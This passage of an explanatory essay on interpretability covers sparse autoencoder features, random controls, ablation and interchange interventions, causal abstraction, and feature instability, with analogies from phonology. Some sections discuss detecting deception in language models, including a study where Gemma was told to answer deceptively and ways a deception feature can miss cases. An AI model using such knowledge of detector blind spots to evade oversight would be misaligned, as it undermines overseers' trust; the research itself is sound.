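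Korznikov and colleagues didn't rely on these two tests, but the ones they used also have limits. In Chanin's audit, sparse probing scores followed true quality reasonably well but stopped distinguishing good dictionaries from better ones, because with 16 features per probe nearly all of them scored above 0.99 on the simplest tasks. With a single feature per probe, he estimates that two scores from single runs must differ by about 0.035 to be meaningfully different. The gap between 0.69 and 0.72 is smaller than that, although Korznikov and colleagues averaged over three runs. Chanin couldn't check interpretability or causal editing against known features, because both need real language. The most reliable test was a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 data sets instead of five, but it still had trouble separating variants of the same design.

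These findings give defenders of dictionaries an answer to the random controls. A tie on a poor test doesn't show that a trained dictionary is no better than a random one, because such a test can give both the same score even when one is better. Korznikov and colleagues largely agree, and present their results as a criticism of the tests, not of sparse autoencoders in general. They recommend that anyone who proposes a new design also train the random controls, because clearly outperforming them would be real evidence.

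They also consider the defence that dictionaries capture properties with groups of features, so judging features one at a time is unfair. When they let the probes use five features instead of one, the trained dictionary's lead at layer 12 grew from about 0.03 to 0.05. They consider this too small to support the claim, and add that researchers label and steer individual features, which would make little sense if only groups had a meaning. This is a fair response to that practice, but dictionaries may still be useful in some other way.

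### An uncertified feature and an absent one

Suppose an analyst finds a dictionary feature that seems to represent deception, and its description predicts with 90 per cent accuracy which texts activate it. Partly random dictionaries average 87 per cent on the same test, so her score is hardly any evidence that the model has a deception feature. It isn't evidence against one either, because a real deception feature could get the same score.

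If the analyst finds no deception feature, she has learned even less, because a feature may be missing from the dictionary but present in the model. In the artificial test, all 3,200 features were present in the activations, but most of the dictionaries missed more than nine-tenths of them. Dictionaries trained from different random starting points also yield different sets of features.

Random controls can strengthen an analyst's evidence that a feature represents deception. She trains several partly random dictionaries on the same activations, and an ordinary dictionary on activations from an untrained copy of the model. From each, she picks the feature that best separates deceptive from honest answers, using the same examples and procedure that she used to find her original feature. She then compares all of these features on new answers, which cover other subjects and were produced without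 any instruction to deceive. If her original feature does no better than the control features, her method or the text is enough to explain its score. If it does clearly better, training has made something available in the activations that neither the method nor the text explains, though it may still be something other than deception.

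## Changing a feature to see whether the model uses it

Controls can show that training has made a property easy to read from a model's activations, but the model may still not use it. To test whether it does, a researcher changes the activation, runs the remaining layers as usual and checks whether the output changes as expected from the feature's label.

### Three ways to change the number of "keys"

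In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb agrees with "keys", although "cabinet" is closer to it. A program that looked only at the previous three words could not choose between "is" and "are". Futrell and Mahowald (2025), in *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models*, report that in sentences like this GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, always gave the correct verb a higher probability than the incorrect one after plural subjects, and did so 79 per cent of the time after singular subjects. People get about 85 per cent right. Something in GPT-2 must therefore carry the subject's number forward to the verb.

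Suppose the activation for "keys" at some layer is (7, 1), and a researcher has found a direction v = (0.6, 0.8) that seems to represent grammatical number. The score of "keys" along this direction is 0.6 × 7 + 0.8 × 1 = 5. Other plural nouns also score about 5, and singular nouns score about −5.

She can ablate the direction, which sets the score to 0, or steer by adding a multiple of v to the activation. She can also do an interchange intervention, which replaces the score with one from another sentence. For example, she runs the model on "The man by the door", where "man" has the activation (5, −10) and a score of −5. She then runs it on "The keys to the cabinet" and changes the score of "keys" to −5, leaving the rest of its activation unchanged. If b is the activation she changes and s is the activation that supplies the score, the result is b + (s·v − b·v)v.

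| Intervention | New activation for "keys" | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | (7, 1) | 5 |
| Ablation | (4, −3) | 0 |
| Steering with α = −10 | (1, −7) | −5 |
| Interchange with "man" | (1, −7) | −5 |

If the model uses this direction for agreement, it should now give "is" a higher probability than "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", but the rest of the sentence should still be about keys rather than a man. Exchanging scores between two plural nouns should change almost nothing. Ablation, which sets the score to 0, is harder to interpret. Here 0 is halfway between singular and plural, so the model might produce either verb. If singular nouns normally scored 0, ablation would make "keys" singular.

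Researchers can also use interchange interventions to test a hypothesis about how a model solves a whole task, within a framework called causal abstraction. They write the hypothesis as an algorithm with an intermediate step, such as "determine whether the subject is plural, then choose the verb". They replace the result of that step with its result for another sentence and work out the algorithm's new output. Then they make the corresponding swap inside the network. If the network's output always matches the algorithm's, the network implements the algorithm, according to this framework. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the two outputs match.

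### Removing what a probe can read

In 2021 Yanai Elazar and colleagues introduced amnesic probing, which tests whether a model uses the information that a probe can detect. They trained a linear probe to predict a property from BERT's activations, removed the direction it had found, and repeated this on what was left until linear probes could no longer predict the property. Then they measured how much worse BERT became at predicting words, and compared this with the effect of removing the same number of random directions.

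A probe's accuracy in reading a property turned out to be a poor guide to how much removing that property affected the model's predictions. For example, probes could tell fairly well whether a word began or ended a phrase, but BERT predicted words about as well without this information. Later researchers added that a small effect proves little if some of the information remains, and that a large effect proves little if the procedure also removes something else.

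In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested which of the features read by a truth probe affect the model's answers. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements, told it to answer deceptively, and looked at whether it said "True" or "False". The probe separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly. Using a dictionary of 16,384 features, they then ranked features by how closely each one's direction aligned with the probe's, and again by how much a small change in the feature's activity would shift the model's preference between "True" and "False". Only two features were in the top 16 of both rankings, and 12 were in the top 100 of both.

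Next they ablated sets of 16 features and counted how many answers changed. They also measured how far the probe's own score moved.

| Features removed | Answers changed | Shift in probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 4.9% |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 16.4% |
| Highest estimated effect on the answer | 5.4% | 5.5% |
| Chosen by alignment and activity together | 17.6% | 39.9% |
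| Random | 0.8% | 0.2% |

The features most aligned with the probe moved the probe's score more than the features high in both rankings did, but changed only half as many answers. One reason is that alignment doesn't measure how active a feature is. A feature with an alignment of 0.9 and an activity of 0.1 contributes 0.09 to the probe's score, while one with an alignment of 0.3 and an activity of 5 contributes 1.5. When Tiwari and colleagues accounted for activity, the features they selected using the probe changed more answers than any other set.

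The paper's title therefore overstates its results. Removing the probe's whole direction changed 18.1 per cent of the answers, so the model uses something along it. Ablating the features most aligned with the probe still changed over seven times as many answers as ablating random ones. In a separate test, the researchers ranked the features on half the statements and ablated them on the other half. Ablating features high in both rankings changed 12.2 per cent of the answers, while ablating an equal number that ranked high only for the probe changed 8.5 per cent, a smaller gap than before. The study shows that, in one layer of one model, a feature's weight in a probe is a poor guide to its effect on the answers.

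"Truth" may not be the right name for what these features do. When Tiwari and colleagues removed the 16 features high in both rankings, 86 of 800 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only four changed the other way. The share of factually correct answers fell from 40 to 33 per cent, so removing them did not make the model honest. The researchers expected the shift towards "False", because removing evidence that a statement is true should favour that answer. But removing a general tendency to say "True" would have the same effect.

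### Plural features in a small model

In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) ran an experiment much like the "keys" experiment on Pythia-70m, an open model with only six layers. They used pairs of sentence beginnings that differ only in the number of one noun, such as "The dog that the woman sees" and "The dogs that the woman sees". They trained sparse autoencoders on the model and searched the dictionaries for features whose activity hardly overlapped between the singular and plural versions. Then they swapped each feature's value between the two versions and measured the effect on 367 pairs of verb forms, such as "says" and "say". If they had used only "is" and "are", they might have found features for the progressive, as in "is running", instead of number.

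Several features that marked plural nouns did not affect the verb. They reliably distinguish "dogs" from "dog", so the label "plural" describes their activity correctly, but a researcher who stopped there would not have known that they play no part in agreement.

Some of the other features had large effects. When Solinsky and Pakhomov replaced one feature's value in the plural sentence with its value from the singular sentence, the model's preference between verb forms moved 64 per cent of the way to its preference in the singular sentence. The opposite change moved it only 21 per cent of the way. The main number feature in Gemma-2-2B had a similar imbalance, but the one in Llama-3.1-8B had the reverse. Nearly all the noun features they found were active for plurals and inactive for singulars, so they concluded that these models mark the plural and treat the singular as the default. Linguists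 have often described number in human languages the same way.

We can't tell from the figures how many features Pythia-70m has for grammatical number. In sentences like the one about the dogs, eight features each shifted the preference towards the singular by between 20 and 64 per cent. These shifts add up to 360 per cent, so they can't be separate parts of one effect. Solinsky and Pakhomov suspect that their dictionaries split some single features into several. Some of the eight also had narrower meanings than "plural". One was most active on words for people, such as "farmers" and "women", and another on words for objects, such as "lamps" and "buckets".

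One feature passed the steering test but had a different role from the one the test suggested. When the researchers strengthened it on the last word of "The dogs that the woman sees", the model strongly favoured plural verbs. But without intervention, the feature's activity in such sentences depended on whether the nearer noun, here "woman", was singular or plural, so the model wasn't using it to make the next verb agree with "dogs". Steering had shown only that the feature could change the verb. The researchers decided that a feature's values in ordinary text must also differ clearly between places where a plural verb is right and places where it is wrong.

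The researchers' best evidence is that the plural feature's supposed role explains an error the model makes as well as its correct answers. After "The boys that the mother", the next verb should be singular, because it belongs to "the mother", but the plural "boys" interferes. The model copies the plural feature onto the words that follow "boys", including "mother". When the researchers removed the feature from "mother", the model's preference for a singular verb rose.

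They also abandoned one line of inquiry because of a control. Attention passes information between words in a language model, and they had trained dictionaries on the vectors it uses to match one word with another. In one important part of the model, removing single features from these vectors weakened the link between a plural noun and a plural verb by more than half in 11.0 per cent of cases, compared with 11.6 per cent when they removed random directions.

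### One mechanism for several constructions

In "I know who the man liked", "who" is the object of "liked" but stands at the beginning of its clause. Linguists call "who" the filler and the empty place after "liked" the gap. "It was the boy that the man liked" and "The bagel, I liked" also have a filler and a gap. Many linguistic theories give all such sentences a common underlying structure. If a model also uses a common structure for them, it should meet Davies's condition of causal systematicity, with one internal cause at work in all of them.

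*Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald, 2025) tests seven constructions in the Pythia models. It uses distributed alignment search, which keeps the model fixed and adjusts a direction until swaps along it have the desired effect, rather than choosing a direction in advance. For example, "I know that the man liked" needs an object, such as "him", but "I know who the man liked" can end there. The method searches for a direction along which replacing the first sentence's value with the second's makes the model predict a full stop instead of "him".

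They trained directions on six of the constructions and tested them on the seventh. As controls, they also tested the directions on two kinds of sentence without a gap. One involved number agreement, and the other contrasted verbs like "ran", which don't need an object, with verbs like "liked". In the second control, the predicted words are again a full stop and "him", so a direction that merely promoted full stops would work there too.

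In single-clause sentences, the directions had significantly larger effects on the new construction than on either control at every position from the filler to the verb. This is stronger evidence than structural priming because the words stay the same and only one part of an activation changes.

The shared mechanism is less uniform than the rule in a grammar book. Standard grammars treat "who" and "what" alike, but swaps worked better between two sentences with "who" than between one with "who" and one with "what", even within the same construction. Directions learned from single-clause sentences also transferred poorly to sentences with two clauses. Their effect dropped at the first verb and recovered only towards the second. Boguraev and colleagues say the model may have a noisy version of the human rule, but point out that the human rule may be just as uneven.

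Desai and Nair's *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) repeated the test on a model trained on about 100 million words, roughly what a child has heard by the age of 12. They compared questions with sentences like "The book, the author read" and again found signs that the two share a mechanism, which varied with the particular words. Children show sensitivity to the dependencies in such sentences at about 18 months, so the model needed far more text than they do.

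### Activations outside the normal range

If a researcher steers "keys" to a score of −500, she gives it an activation that no text would produce, and the response may have little to do with how the model normally works. Ablation can cause the same problem if no real noun scores 0.

Interchange interventions reduce this risk because the new value comes from a real sentence, but they don't remove it, since an ordinary value may form an unusual combination with the rest of the activation. In 2025, Grant and colleagues distinguished departures from the normal range that are harmless because they don't affect later layers from those that trigger computations the model would not otherwise perform.

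Researchers can check whether changing a feature damages the model more generally. In the truth experiment, Tiwari and colleagues found that the model still answered "True" or "False" every time. Removing the 16 features high in both rankings took away 5.7 per cent of the activation's length on average. Removing the 16 most aligned with the probe took away 13.9 per cent but changed fewer answers, so the size of the disturbance doesn't explain the result.

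### Backup pathways

Other components can compensate for a missing one. If someone ablated the number direction on "keys", the model might still output "are", and they might wrongly conclude that it never used the direction.

If an analyst can't find and ablate all the backups, she can replace the feature's value with a different one instead of deleting it. A backup that takes over when information is missing may not react when the information is present but wrong. Neither method is certain to work, so an ablation that has no effect is weaker evidence that the model doesn't use the feature than a successful ablation that passes the controls is evidence that it does.

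### Directions that work without being used

In 2023 Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described how a swap can succeed along a direction the model doesn't use. Suppose one layer represents "key" as (−1, 0) and "keys" as (1, 0). Later layers don't use the first number, and agreement depends on some other part of the model. The second number is 0 for every noun, but if it were positive, the model would predict "are".

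A researcher swaps values along the diagonal between these two numbers. The activations for "keys" and "key" differ by (2, 0), and the part of this difference that lies along the diagonal is (1, 1). Adding it to "key" gives (0, 1). The second number is now positive, so the model outputs "are", and the researcher wrongly concludes that she has found the feature for grammatical number. Her direction combines the first number, which later layers ignore, with the second, which affects the output but is normally inactive.

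Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that an intervention can involve a component the model ignores without being an illusion. Suppose instead that the layer represents "key" as (−1, −1) and "keys" as (1, 1), and that later layers still use only the second number. The words now differ along the diagonal, and the swap turns the activation for "key" into exactly the one for "keys". The second number also distinguishes singular from plural nouns in ordinary sentences.

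Both sides are partly right. Researchers can distinguish the two cases without intervening, by checking whether the part of the activation that changes the output also varies with the property in ordinary text. Solinsky and Pakhomov used a similar check to rule out their misleading plural feature.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that the problem can arise without a dormant route. They tried to make Pythia-1B appear to follow an absurd rule, that male subjects take singular verbs and female subjects take plural ones, as in "The woman next to the counter are". When the method could only rotate the activation before swapping a value, it worked inconsistently. Once it could also stretch and skew two of the rotated dimensions, swapping the value for "man" with the value for "woman" reliably changed the verb.

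The method had connected two unrelated directions, one that distinguishes men from women and one that controls the verb's number. Sutter and colleagues showed this by moving activations within those two dimensions and recording the verbs. The verb changed along a different diagonal from the one that separated men from women. When they repeated the test with real number agreement, moving along the direction that separated singular from plural subjects also changed the verb.

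Their second example is more plausible than the gender rule, which no researcher would believe. To add 27 and 64, a person adds 7 and 4, writes 1 and carries 1 to the tens. An earlier benchmark had suggested that language models might also compute such a "carry" value. If Llama-3.1-8B does, replacing the carry value in this sum with the one from 18 + 11, where there is nothing to carry, should change its answer from 91 to 81. The more flexible method found a direction that could do this. But it had again joined two unrelated directions, and the researchers could use the same carry signal to change the answers by amounts other than ten. When they removed the two dimensions the method had found, the model still got 98.8 per cent of its sums right, compared with 99.1 per cent before. They note that backup pathways might partly explain why accuracy fell so little.

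### Editing a fact and finding where it is stored

In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues tried to locate facts in a language model before editing them. They ran the model on a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and added noise to the vectors for the tower's name, so that the model no longer answered "Paris". Then they restored the original activations one at a time. If restoring an activation brought back "Paris", that activation presumably carried the information. The results pointed to certain components in the middle layers, at the last token of the name. They made their edits there, and the success of those edits seemed to confirm that they had found where the model stored the fact.

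But in 2023 Peter Hase and colleagues also made successful edits in layers where restoring activations had made little difference. Knowing where the restoration effect was strongest hardly helped to predict where an edit would succeed.

One defence of the original finding is that overriding a fact is different from storing it. Each layer adds to the vector it receives, so an edit in one layer can outweigh information from another. A successful edit therefore doesn't show where the fact is stored. Restoring activations may still show which parts of the model normally carry the information.

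### Matching any algorithm to any network

Before swapping a value, distributed alignment search transforms the activation so that one coordinate stands for the variable in the algorithm. This transformation, called an alignment map, is normally a rotation. A rotation can pick out only a straight direction, but a network might represent a variable along a curve or in some more complicated way. It therefore seems reasonable to allow more complicated maps, as long as they are reversible.

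Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without any restriction on the map, the test can't tell which algorithm a network uses, because any network that solves a task counts as implementing every algorithm for that task. The proof assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, as strings of text can, and that the network's layers have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order. It also assumes that different inputs produce different activations at every layer, and that every layer has, for each possible output, some activation that leads to it.

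The map can work like a lookup table. Since each input has its own activation, a complicated enough map can identify the input and assign it the value the algorithm would have computed, even if the network never computed that value. After the swap, the map only has to turn the result into an activation that makes the network give the answer the algorithm requires.

The experiments also included networks that couldn't solve the task, which the theorem doesn't cover. One task was to complete "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". The proposed algorithm checks whether the giver was named first or second, and picks the other person. With a flexible map, this algorithm almost perfectly matched Pythia models that had random weights and had learned nothing. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in a fully trained model, and their accuracy during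 training roughly followed the model's ability to do the task.

A defender of causal abstraction can answer that a lookup table isn't an explanation and should fail on new cases. Sutter and colleagues found some support for this, as the maps had low accuracy on people's names that had not appeared in training. But the maps did well on new sentences with familiar names, so an ordinary held-out test would not have revealed the problem. The researcher has to decide which differences between training and test cases matter.

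The analyst can also allow only linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that nobody has yet found a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly, though small networks trained on artificial tasks have non-linear representations. This makes the restriction reasonable, but most researchers have searched with linear maps, which would not reveal a non-linear representation. *Parasite Features* shows that even a linear map can connect unrelated directions.

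Researchers turned to interventions partly to escape the argument about how powerful a probe should be, and they now have the same argument about alignment maps. A network's response to a particular change is a fact about the network, but a researcher who claims that the change altered only the subject's grammatical number is also assuming something about how the network represents number.

The assumption matters when researchers ask whether a model is lying. Suppose a model answers some questions falsely. Two different algorithms could produce the same false answers. One works out the true answer and then replaces it with a false one, while the other retrieves a false answer that the model learned in training. An unrestricted map could match either algorithm to the model. Swapping values can distinguish the lie from the mistake only if the researcher restricts the map for a reason that doesn't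 depend on which algorithm she expects to find.

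## Which features survive a change in the analyst's choices

An analyst has to find a feature before she can intervene on it, and to find it she has to choose how large to make a dictionary, which texts to train it on, and which random numbers to start from. If another equally sensible choice would have given her different features, she has reason to doubt that hers belong to the model. Linguists faced the same difficulty in the 1930s, when they found that they could divide the sounds of one language into phonemes in several ways.

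### Two inventories for ten syllables

In *The Non-uniqueness of Phonemic Solutions of Phonetic Systems* (1934), Yuen Ren Chao argued that a language has no single correct set of phonemes, and that different sets are good or bad for different purposes. He concluded that linguists should let one another use different sets.

*From non-uniqueness to the best solution in phonemic analysis* (Duanmu, 2017) illustrates Chao's point with the syllables pa, ta, ka, ha, sa, pha, tha, kha, tsa and tsha. (An h after another consonant stands for a puff of air, so "pha" begins like "pin", not "fin".) An analyst can treat everything before the vowel as one consonant or split "tsh" into t, s and h.

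| Analysis | Consonants | Longest syllable |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse | p, t, k, h, s, ph, th, kh, ts, tsh | one consonant and a vowel |
| Fine | p, t, k, h, s | three consonants and a vowel |

Both analyses describe all ten syllables. The fine one has half as many consonants, but it needs longer combinations and a rule to exclude syllables such as "psa".

Duanmu thinks that Chao gave up too soon, because other facts about a language can favour one analysis. In Chinese, "man" rhymes with "luan". This is easier to explain if the u belongs to the beginning of the syllable, so that both syllables end in "an", than if "ua" is a single vowel, which gives the two syllables different vowels. Duanmu compares four analyses of the Chengdu dialect by rhyme and several other criteria, such as which syllables are missing from the dialect, and prefers one with 39 consonants to one with only 12.

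The criteria are open to dispute too. Chao had found that he could group the Mandarin consonants now spelled j, q and x with either of two other series or with neither. Fu (1982), in *"Non-uniqueness" Dies Hard*, applied newer measures of simplicity to these consonants. The measures gave different answers, and Fu concluded the problem remained unsolved.

### What all the descriptions share

Chomsky called theories notational variants if they look different but have the same empirical consequences. Linguists usually use the term as a criticism, but Johnson (2015), in *Notational Variants and Invariance in Linguistics*, thinks variants are useful because comparing them reveals which parts of a theory describe the world. He uses temperature as an example.

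| Scale | Cool | Mild | Hot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celsius | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Fahrenheit | 50 | 68 | 104 |

In Celsius, the hot temperature is twice the mild one, but in Fahrenheit it isn't, so "twice as hot" describes the scale and not the weather. The zero point also depends on the scale. However, the rise from mild to hot is twice the rise from cool to mild on both scales (20 against 10, and 36 against 18). In general, if f is a suitable scale, so is any scale g = αf + β, where α is positive. Subtracting one temperature from another removes β, and dividing one difference by another removes α:

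[g(a) − g(b)] / [g(c) − g(d)] = [f(a) − f(b)] / [f(c) − f(d)]

This ratio is an invariant, meaning that it is the same on every suitable scale. For Johnson, only invariants are empirically meaningful.

Quine argued that if several grammars fit speakers equally well, none can be said to guide them. Johnson accepts that there will always be such rivals, but argues that the parts they all share do guide speakers. In Quine's example, both grammars divide the sentence ABC into the same three parts in the same order. One grammar treats AB as a unit and the other treats BC as one, so on this evidence neither unit counts as real.

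More evidence can change that verdict by ruling out some of the variants. If scientists also require a scale to start at absolute zero, β must be 0, and "twice as hot" becomes meaningful. Likewise, if experiments ruled out every grammar that groups A with B, all the remaining grammars might contain the unit BC.

Johnson concedes that Quine's point would be "potentially devastating" if the variants of a grammar had almost nothing interesting in common. He sees little evidence of this, but admits that nobody can list the variants of a real grammar. Variants can be surprising even in simple cases, such as measuring length. People normally combine lengths by laying rods end to end, so rods of 3 and 4 metres make 7. In 1966 the philosopher Brian Ellis showed that placing the rods at right angles and measuring the diagonal, which gives 5, satisfies the same axioms of measurement.

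Collins (2020), in *Invariance as the Mark of the Psychological Reality of Language*, looks for invariance within a single theory. On his view, a theory is about whatever its explanations always require. Physicists count electric fields as real in this minimal sense, but not electric potentials, which explain nothing that fields don't already explain. Potentials also depend on an arbitrary zero, much as a mountain's height depends on measuring from sea level. Collins argues that explanations in grammar always require speakers' mental states and never require a language outside their heads. For example, English speakers can't understand "What did Mary meet the man that bought?" as asking which thing was bought by the man Mary met, even though that would be a sensible question. Collins attributes this to a limit on speakers, not a property of the sounds, whereas Devitt would attribute it to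 a fact about English sentences.

A feature in a language model can satisfy one version of invariance but not the other. Suppose one dictionary explains a model's lies with a single feature and another explains them equally well with two different ones. These features meet Collins's condition, because each explanation requires its own features, but they fail Johnson's, because no feature belongs to both dictionaries.

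### Why reconstruction can't choose the features

A dictionary rebuilds an activation x as Dz, where D contains the directions and z the amounts (leaving out the constant b). Let P be any invertible matrix, which here is a way of mixing the directions that can be undone. Then

x = Dz = (DP)(P⁻¹z)

The dictionary DP with amounts P⁻¹z gives exactly the same activation as the dictionary D with amounts z, so reconstruction alone can't show which dictionary is right.

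Suppose each activation consists of two numbers. Dictionary A contains the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and dictionary B contains (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1).

| Activation | Amounts in A | Total | Amounts in B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | 4 and 3 | 7 | 5 and 0 | 5 |
| (0, 5) | 0 and 5 | 5 | 0 and 5 | 5 |

Both dictionaries rebuild both activations perfectly, but B does so with a lower total, so its sparsity penalty is smaller. If the analyst adds some texts with the activation (5, 0), A can rebuild it with amounts of 5 and 0. B would need 6.25 and −3.75, and a standard sparse autoencoder doesn't allow negative amounts. The added texts therefore push training towards A, although the model hasn't changed.

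A and B agree on the plane that their directions span, which here is the whole space. If reconstruction were the only evidence, the plane would be meaningful under Johnson's criterion, but the individual directions would not. The sparsity penalty narrows the choice of directions, which is reasonable if models combine only a few features at a time. But the penalty is a preference for short descriptions, like the linguist's preference for simple grammars, and the shortest description need not match how a model works.

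Interventions provide further evidence because they have different effects under A and B. If the analyst removes the first feature from (4, 3), dictionary A leaves (0, 3) and dictionary B leaves (0, 0). She can run the model on both results and see which change in its output matches the label she gave the feature. Two dictionaries that reconstruct equally well may therefore not be notational variants in Johnson's strict sense.

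### Different random seeds

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two dictionaries of 32,768 directions on one layer of the small model Pythia-160M, using the same eight billion tokens in the same order. They changed only the seed, a number that determines the random values training starts from. They then paired each feature in one dictionary with a feature in the other, making the pairs as similar as possible overall. A feature counted as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder directions gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

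The dictionaries shared 42 per cent of their features. For Llama 3 8B, a larger model with a dictionary of about 131,000 directions, the figure was 30 per cent. Adding more seeds only slowly reduced the share of features found in a single dictionary. With nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in each one appeared in none of the others.

Some of the unshared features had clear meanings. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well, scoring 0.87 out of 1. The feature matched to it in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10 and was active on fragments of words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up activations, not a complete list of the features a model truly uses.

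*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports more favourable results. The team trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 directions on a layer of GPT-2. About 52 per cent of features were stable, meaning that they reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other dictionaries, and about 10 per cent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 per cent. These figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones, because the study used a different model and compared only the decoder directions. It counted two directions as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7, which allows an angle of about 46 degrees between them. Directions that match by this standard can be far from identical, though they are much closer than two random directions would be in so many dimensions.

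The stable features also mattered more to the reconstructions and to GPT-2's predictions. Removing them did much more damage to both than removing four times as many unstable features, a ratio the researchers used because unstable features are active less often. Descriptions of unstable features mentioned fragments of words 39 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for stable features. When the researchers repeated the training on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable features disappeared, but many of the features found there still had convincing descriptions. Testing for stability can therefore reveal a failure that doesn't show up in interpretability scores.

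Some instability may arise because the same activations can be described by more than one valid set of features. Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial activations, each with 32 numbers, from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The dictionaries found the other 80 almost every time, but the features they learned for the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time, because each dictionary divided the plane differently. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues likewise argue in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) that a concept with several dimensions can have several valid dictionaries. The days of the week are a plausible example, since Joshua Engels and colleagues found in 2024 that a group of GPT-2's dictionary features arranges them in a circle. A circle has no preferred pair of directions, so analysts should look for the circle itself.

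In GPT-2, the unstable features from different seeds also covered largely the same region of the activation space. This is weaker evidence than the artificial test, because the region spans around 60 per cent of the space's dimensions, by the researchers' measure. Two dictionaries could both cover a region that large without having much else in common.

### Larger dictionaries

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared dictionaries for GPT-2 with between 768 and 98,304 directions. They added features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and checked whether it reconstructed activations better. Some features improved the reconstruction, so they must have carried information the smaller dictionary lacked. For example, the dictionary with 1,536 directions had a feature for the phrase "make sure", and the one with 768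 had nothing similar. Other features made the reconstruction worse because the smaller dictionary already contained the same information in another form, and adding them counted it twice.

Some of these redundant features each resembled several features of the smaller dictionary, which suggests that the larger dictionary had combined them. The sparsity penalty encourages this, as in the earlier example of a direction for plural animals. If a model represents four empires and four kinds of object separately, a dictionary can have eight directions and use two of them for "Roman coin", or have 16, one for each combination, and use only one for it. The analyst has the same choice as Chao's linguist, who could count five consonants that form clusters or ten that stand alone.

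Leask and colleagues then trained a second, smaller autoencoder on the directions of a large dictionary, as if they were activations. This autoencoder broke the direction for Albert Einstein into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with a capital E. When GPT-4o-mini read descriptions of a feature's parts, it picked the right feature from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

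These parts aren't necessarily the model's basic units. The second autoencoder reproduced only 55 per cent of the variation in the directions, so the direction for Einstein may also contain something specific to him. A sparsity constraint also produced the parts, so there is no more reason to think they are real than to think the features they came from are. Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size yields a unique and complete set of indivisible features, and advise researchers to choose a size that suits the task.

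### Splitting and absorption

A general feature in a small dictionary often becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary, which researchers call feature splitting. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a dictionary with one feature for tokens starting with a capital L and another for tokens starting with a lowercase l. This split does little harm if the analyst notices both features.

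Feature absorption is harder to notice. Chanin and colleagues had Gemma-2-2B name the first letters of words, and found a dictionary feature that seemed to mean "starts with S". It was active on most words that start with S but not on "short", although the model could name that word's first letter. A feature for the word "short" was active instead. Its direction was only about a fifth as similar as the first feature's to the direction of a probe for "starts with S", but it was about five times as active, so it contributed about as much along the probe's direction. Ablating the "short" feature strongly affected the model's ability to name the letter, but had no significant effect when the researchers first removed the feature's component along the probe's direction.

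The sparsity penalty explains this result. "Short" always starts with S, so a dictionary can include "starts with S" in its direction for "short" and leave the general feature inactive, which reduces the penalty. The researchers reproduced the effect with four artificial features. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one occurred only together with another, the more specific feature absorbed the general one.

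Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had released. Changing a dictionary's size or sparsity reduced the problem but didn't remove it. They warn that absorption matters most when someone relies on a feature to detect every case of a behaviour such as deception. A "deception" feature could be active on false alibis and false invoices but inactive on phishing emails, because a phishing feature had absorbed those cases.

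### Assumptions built into the method

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur et al., 2025) argues that every sparse autoencoder design assumes something about how models arrange concepts and detects only the concepts that fit. In the standard design, a feature is active when a weighted sum of the activation's numbers exceeds a threshold. Suppose a model arranges water temperatures along a line and the analyst wants a feature for "lukewarm". Any such feature that is active on lukewarm water is also active on everything hotter or everything colder, so no single feature can stand for "lukewarm" alone, even if the model clearly distinguishes it.

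The design also affects how stable the features are. These are results from Gerasimov and colleagues for one layer of GPT-2, at similar levels of sparsity:

| Design | Explained variance | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with a penalty | 0.83 | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 0.88 | 62% | 3% |
| TopK | 0.89 | 52% | 10% |

A method can give the same answer every time and still be wrong, so the design with the most stable features may not find the most real ones. JumpReLU is more stable than TopK here, but when Korznikov and colleagues tested both on artificial activations, TopK recovered far more of the true features. The two experiments used different data, so the comparison is rough.

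Whole explanations of a network have the same problem. A circuit is a set of components that can reproduce some behaviour of the network on its own. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) studied simple logical tasks in networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour and that a single circuit could have several interpretations.

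For example, a network might answer "yes" when exactly one of two statements is true. It could check that at least one is true and that they aren't both true. Or it could check whether only the first is true and whether only the second is. These methods give the same answers in all four possible cases, so, like Quine's grammars, they can't be told apart by their outputs. But their intermediate steps differ. When both statements are true, the check for "at least one is true" passes, while both checks in the other method fail. Swapping intermediate values could reveal which method the network uses, provided the researcher restricts how she matches the steps to activations.

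### Units that the analyst doesn't choose

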